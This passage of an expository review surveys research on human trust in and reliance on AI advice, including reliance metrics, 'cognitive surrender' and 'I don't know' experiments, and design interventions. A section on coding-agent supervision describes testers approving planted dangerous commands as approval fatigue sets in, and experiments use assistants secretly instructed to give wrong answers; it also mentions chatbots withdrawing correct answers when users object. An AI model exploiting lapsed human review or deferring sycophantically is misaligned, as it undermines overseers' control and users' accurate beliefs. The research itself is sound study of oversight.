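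Participants who saw the model's errors had good reason to lose some confidence in it. The researchers had described it as sophisticated and "put together by thoughtful analysts", but its forecasts were off by an average of 23 percentiles. The participants were still wrong to choose forecasts that were off by 27 over the model's.

Later work has qualified the idea that people are averse to algorithms. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people often follow the same advice more readily when they think it comes from an algorithm rather than a person. This is consistent with the earlier experiments, in which people who had not seen the model perform were more confident in it than in themselves. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) likewise cites evidence that people often expect near-perfect performance from algorithms but lose trust in them faster after errors.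 Aversion also seems fairly easy to reduce. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), from the same team as the 2015 experiments, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly.

Researchers now also use the term "algorithm aversion" more broadly. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) applies it to any rejection of correct AI advice, and finds a rate of 45.1% among the general public and 44.4% at the US Military Academy. Some participants may have preferred their own answer, so these figures don't show that they had lost trust after seeing an error.

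### When an AI corrects an expert

People often receive AI advice through a professional, so they may see the AI catch an expert's mistake. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*. Their 157 participants played students planning a semester with an academic adviser. For about half of them, the adviser failed to notice that a chosen course was invalid. Some advisers worked alone and later found the mistake in a rule book. Others asked an AI to check the schedule, or worked with an AI that monitored the conversation and flagged the mistake unprompted. Every student ended up with a valid schedule, but none could verify it independently.

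The adviser's mistake lowered trust in the adviser on every measure. Participants also became less willing to use the same adviser again, on a scale from 1 to 7:

| | No mistake | Mistake, later corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser alone | 6.36 | 4.39 |
| Adviser asks the AI to check | 6.10 | 4.89 |
| AI monitors automatically | 5.93 | 5.32 |

The drop looks smaller with an AI, but the differences between the three arrangements were not statistically significant. Participants who saw the AI catch the mistake did not trust it significantly more than those who saw it when there was nothing to correct. Kim and colleagues suggest that people still hold the human responsible even when an AI visibly contributes to the result, but they did not ask participants who was responsible.

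Guo and Yang's model suggests a simpler explanation. When an AI catches an adviser's mistake, the student sees one failure by the adviser and one success by the AI. If the student's trust in each starts at 0.82, with the same totals and weights as in Priya's case, the failure lowers trust in the adviser to 0.64, while the success raises trust in the AI only to 0.83. A study with 109 people in its AI conditions could easily miss such a small rise. The AI was right every time, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when an AI wrongly corrects an expert.

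An adviser who lets clients watch an AI catch her mistakes may lose their trust, even though the check protects them. She therefore has a reason to run it before they arrive.

### Apologies and self-correction

A system can also correct its own mistakes. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026), a social chatbot called Drew made a factual error. Self-correction was the only strategy that fixed the error without damaging Drew's credibility. Participants took Drew's willingness to admit the mistake as a sign of honesty. When Drew did not correct itself, some participants decided its earlier friendliness had been manipulative. Even after Drew corrected itself, some participants trusted it less than they had before the error.

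Self-correction can also restore the feedback loop for people like Tom who don't check a system's answers, because they learn of failures they would otherwise have missed. They may trust the system less, but their trust will be better calibrated. As with explanations, this works only if the system responds differently when it is wrong, which here means withdrawing wrong answers more often than right ones. A chatbot that withdraws correct answers whenever a user objects may seem just as honest as one that withdraws only its mistakes.

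*Who's Sorry Now* (2025) compared three kinds of apology from chatbots built on language models: a stock phrase, an expression of empathy and an explanation of what had gone wrong. People generally preferred explanations, but they disagreed about the right apology when the model had made something up (a hallucination). The study measured preferences after a single scripted apology and had no condition without an apology, so it can't show whether apologizing is better than just fixing the answer.

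Research on robots suggests that apologies, explanations and promises become less effective at restoring trust as failures accumulate (*WSM-Aware HRI*, 2026). *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) cites an experiment in which a robot that promised to do better and then failed again lost more trust than one that had not responded to its failure at all. Chatbots could easily break such promises too, since a chatbot may not remember in its next conversation that it promised to be more careful.

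### How people supervise coding agents

Most of these experiments lasted an hour or less. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses records of real work with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. At the time, users had to approve each of Claude Code's actions by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions of experience used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 used it in over 40%.

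Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32% of interruptions, was to supply missing technical information or a correction. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise the agent, but instead of approving each step in advance as beginners do, they let it work and step in when something seems wrong.

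Growing trust is only one possible explanation. Experienced users may give the agent harder tasks, which need more human input, or they may have found the setting that stops the prompts. People whose first experiences were bad may have stopped using the agent, so those who reach 750 sessions are probably more satisfied than the average beginner. Code is also unusually easy to test, and Anthropic notes that supervision may change more slowly, or differently, in fields where checking a result takes as much expertise as producing it.

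If the explanation is right, the single monitoring cost in the formulas of Loi and colleagues doesn't capture everything that changes. Suppose Priya spends ten minutes of her first session approving 40 actions one by one. A year later she approves nothing in advance but spends ten minutes watching the agent and stopping it when necessary. If her monitoring cost and expected gains are the same, the formula gives the same level of trust. But she now lets the agent act before she has judged each action. Anthropic did not report how much time users spent on supervision, so we can't tell from its data whether the total monitoring cost rises or falls with experience.

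The same amount of time spent reviewing an agent's work can also give very different amounts of protection. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests for permission but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. In an experiment, researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command while 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

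The testers worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was about to make the automated check the default. But the decline within a session is what the loop would produce. After 50 harmless requests, a tester has good reason to expect another and little reason to read it closely. Fatigue would have the same effect, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. In either case, a beginner who approves every action may be supervising the agent less than one would infer from the number of clicks.

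Since August 2026, new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans have used the automated check by default. A beginner who never opens the settings now lets the agent act without asking her, whether or not she trusts it. Researchers can therefore no longer treat automatic approval as a sign that a user has come to trust the agent.

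## Measuring trust and reliance, and what experiments on AI advice find

Researchers can study people's trust in an AI system with questionnaires, which measure attitudes such as the belief that the system is trustworthy. They can also record how often people follow its advice, which measures reliance, and how much time or money people spend checking it, which measures monitoring.

These measures can give different impressions of the same person. For the four people who asked a coding agent to fix a sales tax error, they would probably look like this:

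| | Questionnaire score | Changes accepted | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Priya**, who knows the agent's good record | High | Nearly all | Little |
| **Tom**, who has no opinion of the agent | Hard to predict | All | None |
| **Marta**, who thinks it is good but reads everything | High | Nearly all | A lot |
| **Jonas**, who thinks it is careless | Low | Those that pass his tests | A lot |

Priya, Tom and Marta have the same acceptance rate. The questionnaire may distinguish Priya, who has paradigmatic trust, from Tom, who has deviant simple trust, but only the record of checking distinguishes Priya from Marta. Tom is hard to classify even with both measures, because he has to answer a question about something he has never considered.

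Some researchers use only one measure and call it trust. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reanalyses an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, in which the original researchers measured trust by how often participants accepted the AI's recommendations. By that measure, Marta and Priya trust their agents equally, because they accept recommendations equally often.

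### What a trust score means

Benk, Kerstan and colleagues (2024), in *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI*, reviewed 1,156 articles published since 2000 that measured people's trust in AI. The subject has grown quickly. Their Google Scholar search for "trust in AI" returned 157 results for all years up to 2017 and 7,310 for 2021 to 2023. They conclude that most of the research is still exploratory and lacks theories suited to particular contexts, and that Western perspectives and technical fields dominate it. Researchers also move on to new applications of AI so fast that they seldom study trust in depth.

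Benk and colleagues included studies of behaviour if the researchers called it trust, but excluded studies of reliance. They could therefore include one experiment that counted accepted advice and exclude another because its researchers called the same measure reliance.

Questionnaires have a similar problem. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) asked participants how far they agreed that they could trust the AI, that it was trustworthy, that they could trust it for reliable support, and that they trusted it to keep their best interests in mind. People who agreed with one statement tended to agree with the others (Cronbach's alpha was 0.89). But agreeing that the AI is trustworthy is close to reflective trust, while the statement about best interests is closer to Baier's good will. None of the four statements mentions relying on the AI without checking,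 so Priya and Marta could give identical answers.

It is also unclear what trust scores mean. In *The Value of Measuring Trust in AI*, Benk, Tolmeijer and colleagues (2022) ask how a score of 5 on a seven-point scale differs from a 6, and whether the step from 4 to 5 is the same size. They argue that answering these questions requires a theory that connects trust to quantities such as risk. Two passengers in self-driving cars could give the same score even if one risks only a delay and the other risks death. The formulas of Loi and colleagues would give the scores a definite meaning if researchers could validate them.

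Benk and colleagues also doubt that researchers can compare two versions of a system by their trust scores without first understanding the scores. This seems too strict. If researchers show an explanation to a random half of the participants, and that half gives clearly higher scores, the explanation probably changed their attitude. But the researchers can't say whether the change is large or an improvement.

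Trust scores predict behaviour to some extent. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who scored higher on a questionnaire about trust and reliance followed the AI's recommendations more often. The correlation was 0.425, so the scores accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often people followed them. People who made more use of the underlying evidence tended to have lower scores, which fits Keren's view that trusting someone conflicts with looking for evidence.

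### Following good advice and rejecting bad advice

A person who follows most of an AI's advice may be using it well or badly, depending on which advice she follows. Researchers often report the share of correct advice people followed and the share of incorrect advice they rejected. Schemmer and colleagues object that these measures don't distinguish people the AI persuaded from people who already agreed with it. To tell the two groups apart, they ask participants to decide alone before seeing the advice, then let them change their decisions.

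They then consider only the cases in which the AI disagreed with the person's first decision and one of the two was right. *Relative AI reliance* is the share of cases with a wrong person and a right AI in which the person switches to the AI's answer:

RAIR = switches to the right advice / cases where the person was wrong and the AI right

*Relative self-reliance* is the share of cases with a right person and a wrong AI in which the person holds firm:

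RSR = right decisions kept / cases where the person was right and the AI wrong

Suppose Grace, the triage nurse, decides whether each of 100 patients is urgent, sees the tool's suggestion and decides again:

| Grace's first decision | Tool's suggestion | Patients | Grace's final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | Unchanged |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | Switches for 15 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | Holds firm for 4 |
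| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | Unchanged |

Her relative AI reliance is 15/20, or 0.75, and her relative self-reliance is 4/10, or 0.4. She is much better at accepting a correction than at resisting a mistake. Now suppose her colleague Omar makes the same first decisions, but switches in 19 of the 20 cases where the tool could correct him and holds firm in 8 of the 10 where it could mislead him:

| | Grace | Omar |
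|---|---|---|
| Final decisions that agree with the tool | 91% | 91% |
| Decisions changed after seeing the suggestion | 21% | 21% |
| Relative AI reliance | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Relative self-reliance | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Correct final decisions | 79% | 87% |

A hospital that recorded only how often the nurses agreed with the tool, or how often they changed their minds, would conclude that they used it equally well.

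The two ratios have to be read together. If a nurse switched to the AI's answer in a random 70% of disagreements, her relative AI reliance would be about 0.7 and her relative self-reliance about 0.3. Whatever percentage she chose, the ratios would add up to about 1. Grace's add up to 1.15, so she can tell good suggestions from bad ones only slightly better than chance. Omar's add up to 1.75, so he can tell them apart much better than chance.

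People sometimes do better with low self-reliance. The tool is right for 80 of the 100 patients, so Grace would have done slightly better by following it every time, even though her relative self-reliance would then have been zero. Schemmer and colleagues accept that people should always follow an AI that is better than they are on average if its errors are random and nobody can detect them. They call reliance appropriate when the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. Omar's 87% meets that standard, but Grace's 79% does not because the tool alone would have scored 80%.

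Neither ratio reflects how much an error matters. If the two right decisions that Omar abandoned concerned heart attacks, and Grace's six only led to some patients being seen early, Grace might have done less harm. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* measures reliance by the payoffs of people's decisions instead of how often they accept advice.

The two ratios can move in opposite directions in real experiments too. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance compared with feature-based explanations, but lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation. The estimates were imprecise, but a researcher who looked only at corrected mistakes would have recommended the examples and missed that they also made people easier to mislead.

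### Three views of appropriate reliance

For *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), Raees and Papangelis searched for experiments since 2018 that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour, and found 22. Ten took what they call the traditional view, ten used the approach of Schemmer and colleagues, which they call the appropriateness view, and two took the dominance view, which Federico Cabitza and colleagues proposed. The views give different names to the same behaviour:

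| First decision | AI advice | Final decision | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial under-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
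| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental under-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |

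The traditional view considers only the advice and the final decision. Grace ends up with the tool's wrong answer for 16 of the 20 patients it misjudges, an over-reliance rate of 80%. But she had already made the same mistake for ten of those 16 before she saw the suggestion. The appropriateness view leaves those ten out. Of the ten patients that remain, she switched to the tool's wrong answer for six, a rate of 60%. Omar's rate is 60% on the traditional view and 20% on the appropriateness view. Two papers that use different views could therefore report very different amounts of over-reliance from the same behaviour.

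The dominance view is about a system's influence over its users and whether that influence helps or harms them. It covers all eight cases, but its vocabulary is confusing. Someone who drops a wrong answer because the AI gave her the right one shows "beneficial over-reliance", which most other researchers would call appropriate reliance.

The appropriateness view isolates the AI's influence best, but it requires people to record their own answer before they see the AI's. Few people do this before asking a chatbot, and having just committed to an answer may make them less willing to drop it. The method also needs questions with a known right answer, and Raees and Papangelis note that much of what generative AI produces has none. For example, there was no single correct hotel for Nadia's assistant to choose.

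Raees and Papangelis also argue that researchers cannot tell from trust scores whether people rely on AI appropriately. For instance, a user may give a high score to a system that usually agrees with her, even if both are often wrong. Their review compares methods and does not pool the correlations between trust and behaviour, so it can't show that the two are unrelated. But their argument holds even if trust scores help to predict how much advice someone will follow, because that amount does not show whether the reliance is appropriate. Grace and Omar, for example, followed the same amount.

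The evidence on appropriate reliance has limits. Twenty of the 22 experiments used lay people or crowd workers as participants, and seven used a simulated AI. Most of the studies observed people in a single session, so they provide little evidence about how reliance develops with experience.

### The "cognitive surrender" experiments

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested what happens when an AI gives confident wrong answers to reasoning puzzles. They use the term *cognitive surrender* for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, and contrast it with *cognitive offloading*, in which people use a tool to support their own reasoning.

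Across three experiments, 1,372 people attempted seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people first think it costs 10.

In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone, and 238 could consult an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the assistant give the right answer to about half of the puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, with a short explanation each time. Participants could ignore it, and many did:

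| | Assistant set to be right | Assistant set to be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Participants consulted it | 54.4% | 52.8% |
| Those who consulted it followed its answer | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| Correct answers overall | 71.0% | 31.5% |

People who worked alone got 45.8% right. Compared with them, people with access to the assistant were about 25 percentage points more accurate when the assistant was right and about 14 points less accurate when the assistant was wrong.

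When people consulted the assistant and it gave a wrong answer, they accepted that answer about 80% of the time. They consulted it on about 53% of the puzzles for which it was set to be wrong, so they followed a wrong answer on about 42% of those puzzles (0.528 × 0.798).

Even that figure overstates the assistant's influence. Its wrong answers were ones that already tempt people, and participants who worked alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong. Because Shaw and Nave did not record a first answer, they can't distinguish people the assistant misled from those who would have made the same mistake alone. Schemmer and colleagues designed their ratios to separate these cases. The drop of 14 points is better evidence of harm because the researchers randomly assigned access to the assistant.

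The measure of surrender has a related weakness, because it records only the result of a decision and the amount of scrutiny has to be inferred. When participants consulted the assistant and it was wrong, Shaw and Nave counted following it as surrender, and rejecting it and answering correctly as offloading. Across all three experiments, 73.2% of these cases were surrender and 19.7% were offloading. In the other 7.1%, people rejected the AI's answer but still answered incorrectly. Someone who worked hard on the puzzle, fell for the tempting answer and then saw the assistant agree would count as having surrendered, while someone who copied a right answer without reading the explanation would not.

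Participants with access to the assistant averaged 77.0% confidence in their answers, compared with 65.3% for those who worked alone, though about half of what the assistant told them was wrong. Their confidence did not fall significantly as the number of wrong answers increased.

In the second experiment, some participants had only 30 seconds for each puzzle. Time pressure made them less accurate, but those who consulted the assistant followed its wrong answers about as often (72.3%) as those who consulted it with unlimited time (74.6%). This doesn't support the idea that people follow bad advice mainly because they are rushed.

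Money and feedback made more difference. In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they received, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also followed 92.2% of the right answers, compared with 87.6%, so they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones rather than just more suspicious. The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback, and most chatbot users don't get feedback after every answer.

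### The "I don't know" experiments

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. They tested whether people still decline to answer a question when they don't know the answer but an AI offers one.

Every participant got the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as which vehicle Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. The AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, answered that it was a Fiat 500, but it was a Toyota. The researchers chose details that rarely appear in text online so that the model would make up its answers, and it was wrong almost every time. They didn't tell participants which model it was.

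In the first experiment, participants without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and those who could consult it declined 6%. The live model had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with recorded answers. The rates were then 44% and 3%.

Nobody lost anything by guessing in these two experiments. In later ones, some participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. The third of the paper's four numbered studies, with 843 people, reminded them of this before every question. The wrong answers in the last column are the remainder after the other two:

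| | Declined to answer | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| AI available, no money at stake | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| No AI, money at stake | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| AI available, money at stake | 8% | 16% | 76% |

With no money at stake, the share of wrong answers was 47 percentage points higher among people who could use the AI. About 30 of those points correspond to people answering when they would otherwise have declined, and 17 to a loss of right answers. So besides filling gaps in people's knowledge, the AI led some of them to give up right answers that they knew or could have guessed.

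Participants were more careful when money was at stake. They consulted the AI for 4.5 of the six questions on average instead of 5.3, and gave more right answers. But at the rates in the table, those with access to the AI would still have lost about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with 3 cents for people without it.

People can be affected by an AI's advice without seeking it out. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically beside each question, as a summary does in many search engines. Without money at stake, the share of questions people declined to answer fell from 35% to 1%.

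One experiment also measured confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. With no money at stake, the average was 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it. Most of this rise can't be explained by people without AI writing "I don't know" and presumably reporting low confidence. They did this for only 17% of the questions, and even if they had reported zero confidence each time, the average for their remaining answers would have been about 36.

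The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* combines the most striking numbers. It reports that willingness to say "I don't know" fell from 44% to 3%, accuracy fell from 27% to 9%, and confidence rose from 30% to 76%. All three changes are in the paper, but they did not occur in the same group of people. The drop in willingness to say "I don't know" comes from the repeat of the first experiment. The rise in confidence comes from the experiment that measured confidence, where only 17% of answers without AI were "I don't know". The accuracy figures pool the groups that had no money at stake.

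The experiments used only one kind of question and small sums of money. The researchers also counted a hesitant guess such as "green?" as an answer, so some participants who answered may still have been expressing doubt.

### How often the AI was wrong

Both teams made their AI err far more often than most users would tolerate, because people's response to errors is hard to study when errors are rare. The high error rate affects how far the results apply to ordinary use.

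In the first Wharton experiment, the assistant helped on balance even though it was wrong about half the time. When its right and wrong answers are weighted equally, people with access got about 51% of the puzzles right, compared with 46% for those without. If people behaved the same way with an assistant that was right 90% of the time, they would get about 67% right. By the same calculation, access would reduce accuracy only if the assistant were right less than about 36% of the time.

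People would probably behave differently, however. Those who rarely met an error would have less reason to look for one, and might follow even more of the wrong answers. In the film experiments, Marcoccia and colleagues did not test an AI that was usually right, and they say people's reluctance to decline might change with one that was. They did put their questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which all failed on Monica's vehicle but were often right about the other details.

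The error rate can also make the same behaviour look good or bad. Suppose that a new feature makes people follow an AI's advice more often by an amount d, whether the advice is right or wrong. If the AI is right in a share a of cases, the share of decisions that count as appropriate changes by:

a × d − (1 − a) × d = (2a − 1) × d

If people follow 10 percentage points more of the AI's advice without getting better at spotting errors, the share of cases in which they follow correct advice or reject wrong advice rises by 5 points when the AI is right 75% of the time. That share stays the same when the AI is right half of the time, and falls by 9 points when the AI is right 5% of the time.

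In a real experiment, reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations also raised appropriate reliance, by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the share of wrong advice that participants rejected did not change significantly (37.7% with explanations and 40.0% without). The paper therefore warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

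Marcoccia and colleagues make the stronger claim that participants can't have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the AI was nearly always wrong. But the participants had no way of knowing it was unreliable. They knew only that an AI was offering an answer to a question about a film, which many people would expect an AI to get right. In the terms of the incremental model, they had no objective epistemic reason to rely on the AI but may have had a subjective one. To show that they were being unreasonable, the researchers would have to give them evidence of the errors and see whether they kept following the advice.

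When an AI is almost always wrong, people have almost no chance to under-rely on it, and relative AI reliance can't be calculated because there are hardly any cases in which the AI could correct someone. Under-reliance is common elsewhere, though. *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (University of Milano-Bicocca, 2026) describes research in which people made less use of good advice than they could have.

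Participants in the Wharton study accepted wrong answers from the assistant, but they also showed some under-reliance. When the assistant would have given the right answer if asked, they still got 29% of the puzzles wrong, mostly because they hadn't asked it. They couldn't know in advance that it would be right, so this may have been reasonable caution.

### Reliance without belief

In both sets of experiments, large numbers of people adopted an AI's answers, apparently without much checking. This is consistent with the suggestion by Ferrario, Loi and Viganò that many end users have simple trust in AI without believing that it is trustworthy. But people would also do this if they had paradigmatic trust and falsely believed that the AI was trustworthy.

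The evidence slightly favors the explanation that people followed the assistant because they believed it, rather than to save effort. Shaw and Nave asked participants three questions about their trust in AI. In the first experiment, participants who scored one standard deviation higher on trust had about 3.5 times the odds of following a wrong answer. If people had followed the assistant purely to save effort, trust should have mattered less. However, the questions were about AI in general, and someone may trust AI without having a view on how well this assistant solves puzzles. Participants also answered the questions after the puzzles, so their experience with the assistant could have changed their trust.

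Marcoccia and colleagues did not measure trust. People with access to the AI were highly confident, which suggests that many believed its answers. But someone can believe that one answer is right without believing that the system should be relied on unchecked, and some participants may have become confident only after adopting the answer. The researchers leave the cause open. People may have trusted the AI, they may have felt that answering took less effort once an answer was in front of them, or the AI's fluent wording may have suppressed their doubts.

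Even the lack of checking is partly an assumption, because Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether participants looked for the answer elsewhere.

To find simple trust without belief, researchers would have to ask people beforehand how often they expect the system to be right about this kind of question, and whether they think that is often enough to rely on it unchecked. They would also have to record any checks people make. If they also varied the system's accuracy between groups, they could test whether people's trust was warranted.

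Asking beforehand may change the result, because someone like Tom might form an opinion only when asked. Something similar may have happened in the film experiment where participants rated their confidence after every question. Those without AI declined to answer only 17% of the time, compared with 32% to 44% in the other film experiments without money at stake. The researchers suspected that the ratings had encouraged people to guess, and dropped them from later experiments. A study of belief could ask a random half of its participants and compare how much each half relies on the system and checks it.

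## Designing systems so that people rely on them appropriately

Designers can easily make people follow an AI's advice more, for instance by adding persuasive explanations, or follow it less, by adding warnings. Helping people tell good advice from bad is harder. Researchers have tried improving the cues that shape users' beliefs, giving users reasons they can check, interrupting them before they accept an answer, and teaching them how AI works.

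### Telling users about a system's limits

Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested whether lay people judge a system more accurately after learning where it fails. They asked 418 people in the UK to assess an AI's results for 15 photographs of moles. Each result came with a melanoma score, a score for the prediction's likely reliability, and a map of the areas that most influenced the prediction. Beforehand, one group saw no example results, and three others saw either two confident results, two unconfident ones or one of each. A fifth group saw one of each and also learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the result.

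For each photograph, participants rated their trust in the result and estimated its accuracy. The researchers compared both with six measures of the system's performance. The group warned about the distortions differed significantly from the group that saw no examples in three of the six comparisons for trust and four of the six for estimated accuracy. But it did not differ significantly from the group that saw one example of each type, so the experiment doesn't show that the warning had any effect beyond that of the examples.

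Participants' ratings did not become better calibrated over the 15 photographs either. They were never told the correct diagnoses, so they had little to learn from.

Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered far more than what they learned beforehand. The set of photographs explained about 31% of the variation in how far trust ratings were from the system's performance, and the introduction only about 3%. But part of the 31% would arise even if nobody noticed how well the system was doing. If everyone rated their trust at 70%, people would look perfectly calibrated if the system got 70% of their set right, and 20 points off if it got 50% right. The set explained only 6.4% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves.

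Indicators of confidence have a different weakness, in that people disagree about what they mean. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight chatbot users. Some read a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was right or that came from its source. One assumed that a very confident chatbot had already checked its answer, "So I wouldn't need to do that". In an experiment with 5,151 people, indicators of confidence and sources slightly changed first impressions of an answer, but the effect disappeared once participants learned whether it was correct. The small size of the first effect matters more than its disappearance, because people usually have to decide before they know whether an answer is correct, and they no longer need an indicator afterwards.

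Warnings can make people rely less on AI advice without helping them tell good advice from bad. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment in which 400 people used a language model's advice to answer logic questions and estimate numbers from images. The researchers tried a permanent disclaimer, highlights on words where the model's uncertainty was high, and advice that only implied the answer. Each reduced over-reliance in at least some conditions, but they generally did not improve appropriate reliance.

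### Reasons that users can check

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced trivia players who competed in teams, each with two AI teammates. For some questions, a team first agreed on its own answer, then saw both AIs' answers with confidence scores and explanations, and gave a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. Even someone who always chose a correct AI answer when there was one would have scored only 77.6%.

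In a study by Gor and colleagues, teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when an AI's explanation cited specific clues from the question. The paper doesn't give the underlying rates, so the increase could be 12 percentage points or a relative 12%. The study was also observational, and AIs that cite clues well may give better answers for other reasons, so the result doesn't prove that the citations changed the players' minds.

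One team had the same answer as an AI that was 95% confident, but switched to the correct answer, which came from another AI that was 80% confident. The team said it switched because the second AI's explanation cited the text of the question.

However, players were also drawn to explanations that only looked well grounded. Quotation marks predicted which explanation they would choose with 70% accuracy, but were a weak sign that the AI was right. How well an explanation showed an understanding of the question predicted correctness with 76% accuracy, but had little influence on players. A developer who added quotation marks to every explanation might therefore increase trust without making the answers more accurate.

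The players, unlike the people who assessed moles, found out how their answers had scored. When the two AIs disagreed, the rate at which teams picked the right one rose from 27.1% to 75.0% during the tournament. The questions and AI teammates changed between rounds, which may account for some of the improvement, but feedback probably helped.

Sources seem to be more useful than explanations. *PaperTrail* (2026) summarizes an experiment in which explanations made people rely more on a language model's right and wrong answers alike, while sources that people could verify reduced over-reliance on wrong ones. In a tutoring task, *AI Knows Best?* (2025) found that written reasoning also increased over-reliance, though highlighting parts of the text did not. This is likely because the model that produces a wrong answer also writes the explanation, which therefore tends to support that answer, while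 a source is independent of the model and can contradict it. But sources help only if people read them, and Warren and colleagues cite evidence that people often ignore links and engage more with evidence shown on the same page.

### Interrupting quick acceptance

A *cognitive forcing function* is a feature that makes people stop and think before they decide, such as a checklist or a doctor's "diagnostic time-out". Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them on 199 people who had to reduce the carbohydrates in pictured meals by replacing one ingredient with another. A simulated AI offered suggestions with explanations, but in a quarter of cases it picked the wrong ingredient to remove. In the ordinary designs, its suggestion appeared immediately. In the forcing designs, participants saw it only after making their own decision, waiting 30 seconds, or clicking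 a button.

The results for the ingredient to remove were:

| | No AI | Immediate suggestion | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Chose correctly when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose correctly over all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance, but when the AI was wrong, participants still did much worse than people without AI. For the complete decision, including the replacement, over-reliance fell only from 30% to 26%, which could have been due to chance.

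Forcing also did not significantly improve results overall. A rough calculation from the averages suggests that correct choices fell from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right. This fits the warning in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) that forcing can cause under-reliance.

The more participants trusted and liked a design, the worse they did when the AI was wrong. A company that chose the design users preferred could easily pick the one that misled them most. Forcing helped participants who enjoy effortful thinking more than it helped the rest. When the AI was wrong, correct complete decisions rose from 2% to 11% in the first group and from 3% to 6% in the second, where the increase was not statistically significant.

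Many newer systems show users a plan before or alongside the finished work. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) asked 214 people to review GPT-4o's plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a deliberate mistake, such as a missing step. One group answered questions about the plan's assumptions, another considered what would happen if an important step changed, a third did both, and a fourth had no prompts. The group that examined assumptions accepted the fewest flawed plans, but the difference was significant only when compared with the "what if" group, not with the group that had no prompts.

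The paper's adjusted analysis seems to contradict this result, because it gives the assumptions group lower odds of judging a plan accurately than the group without prompts. It also reverses the raw finding that people judged flawed plans less accurately than sound ones. One possible explanation is that the analysis counted inaccurate judgements as accurate, in which case the adjusted result would favour the assumptions prompts. Until someone resolves this, the experiment is evidence that one type of prompt works better than another, but not that either works better than none.

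The effect of interruptions can also wear off. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites evidence that forcing may worsen *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily, and mentions "alert fatigue" among physicians. The testers in Anthropic's experiment, who refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, may have had the same problem.

### Teaching people how AI works

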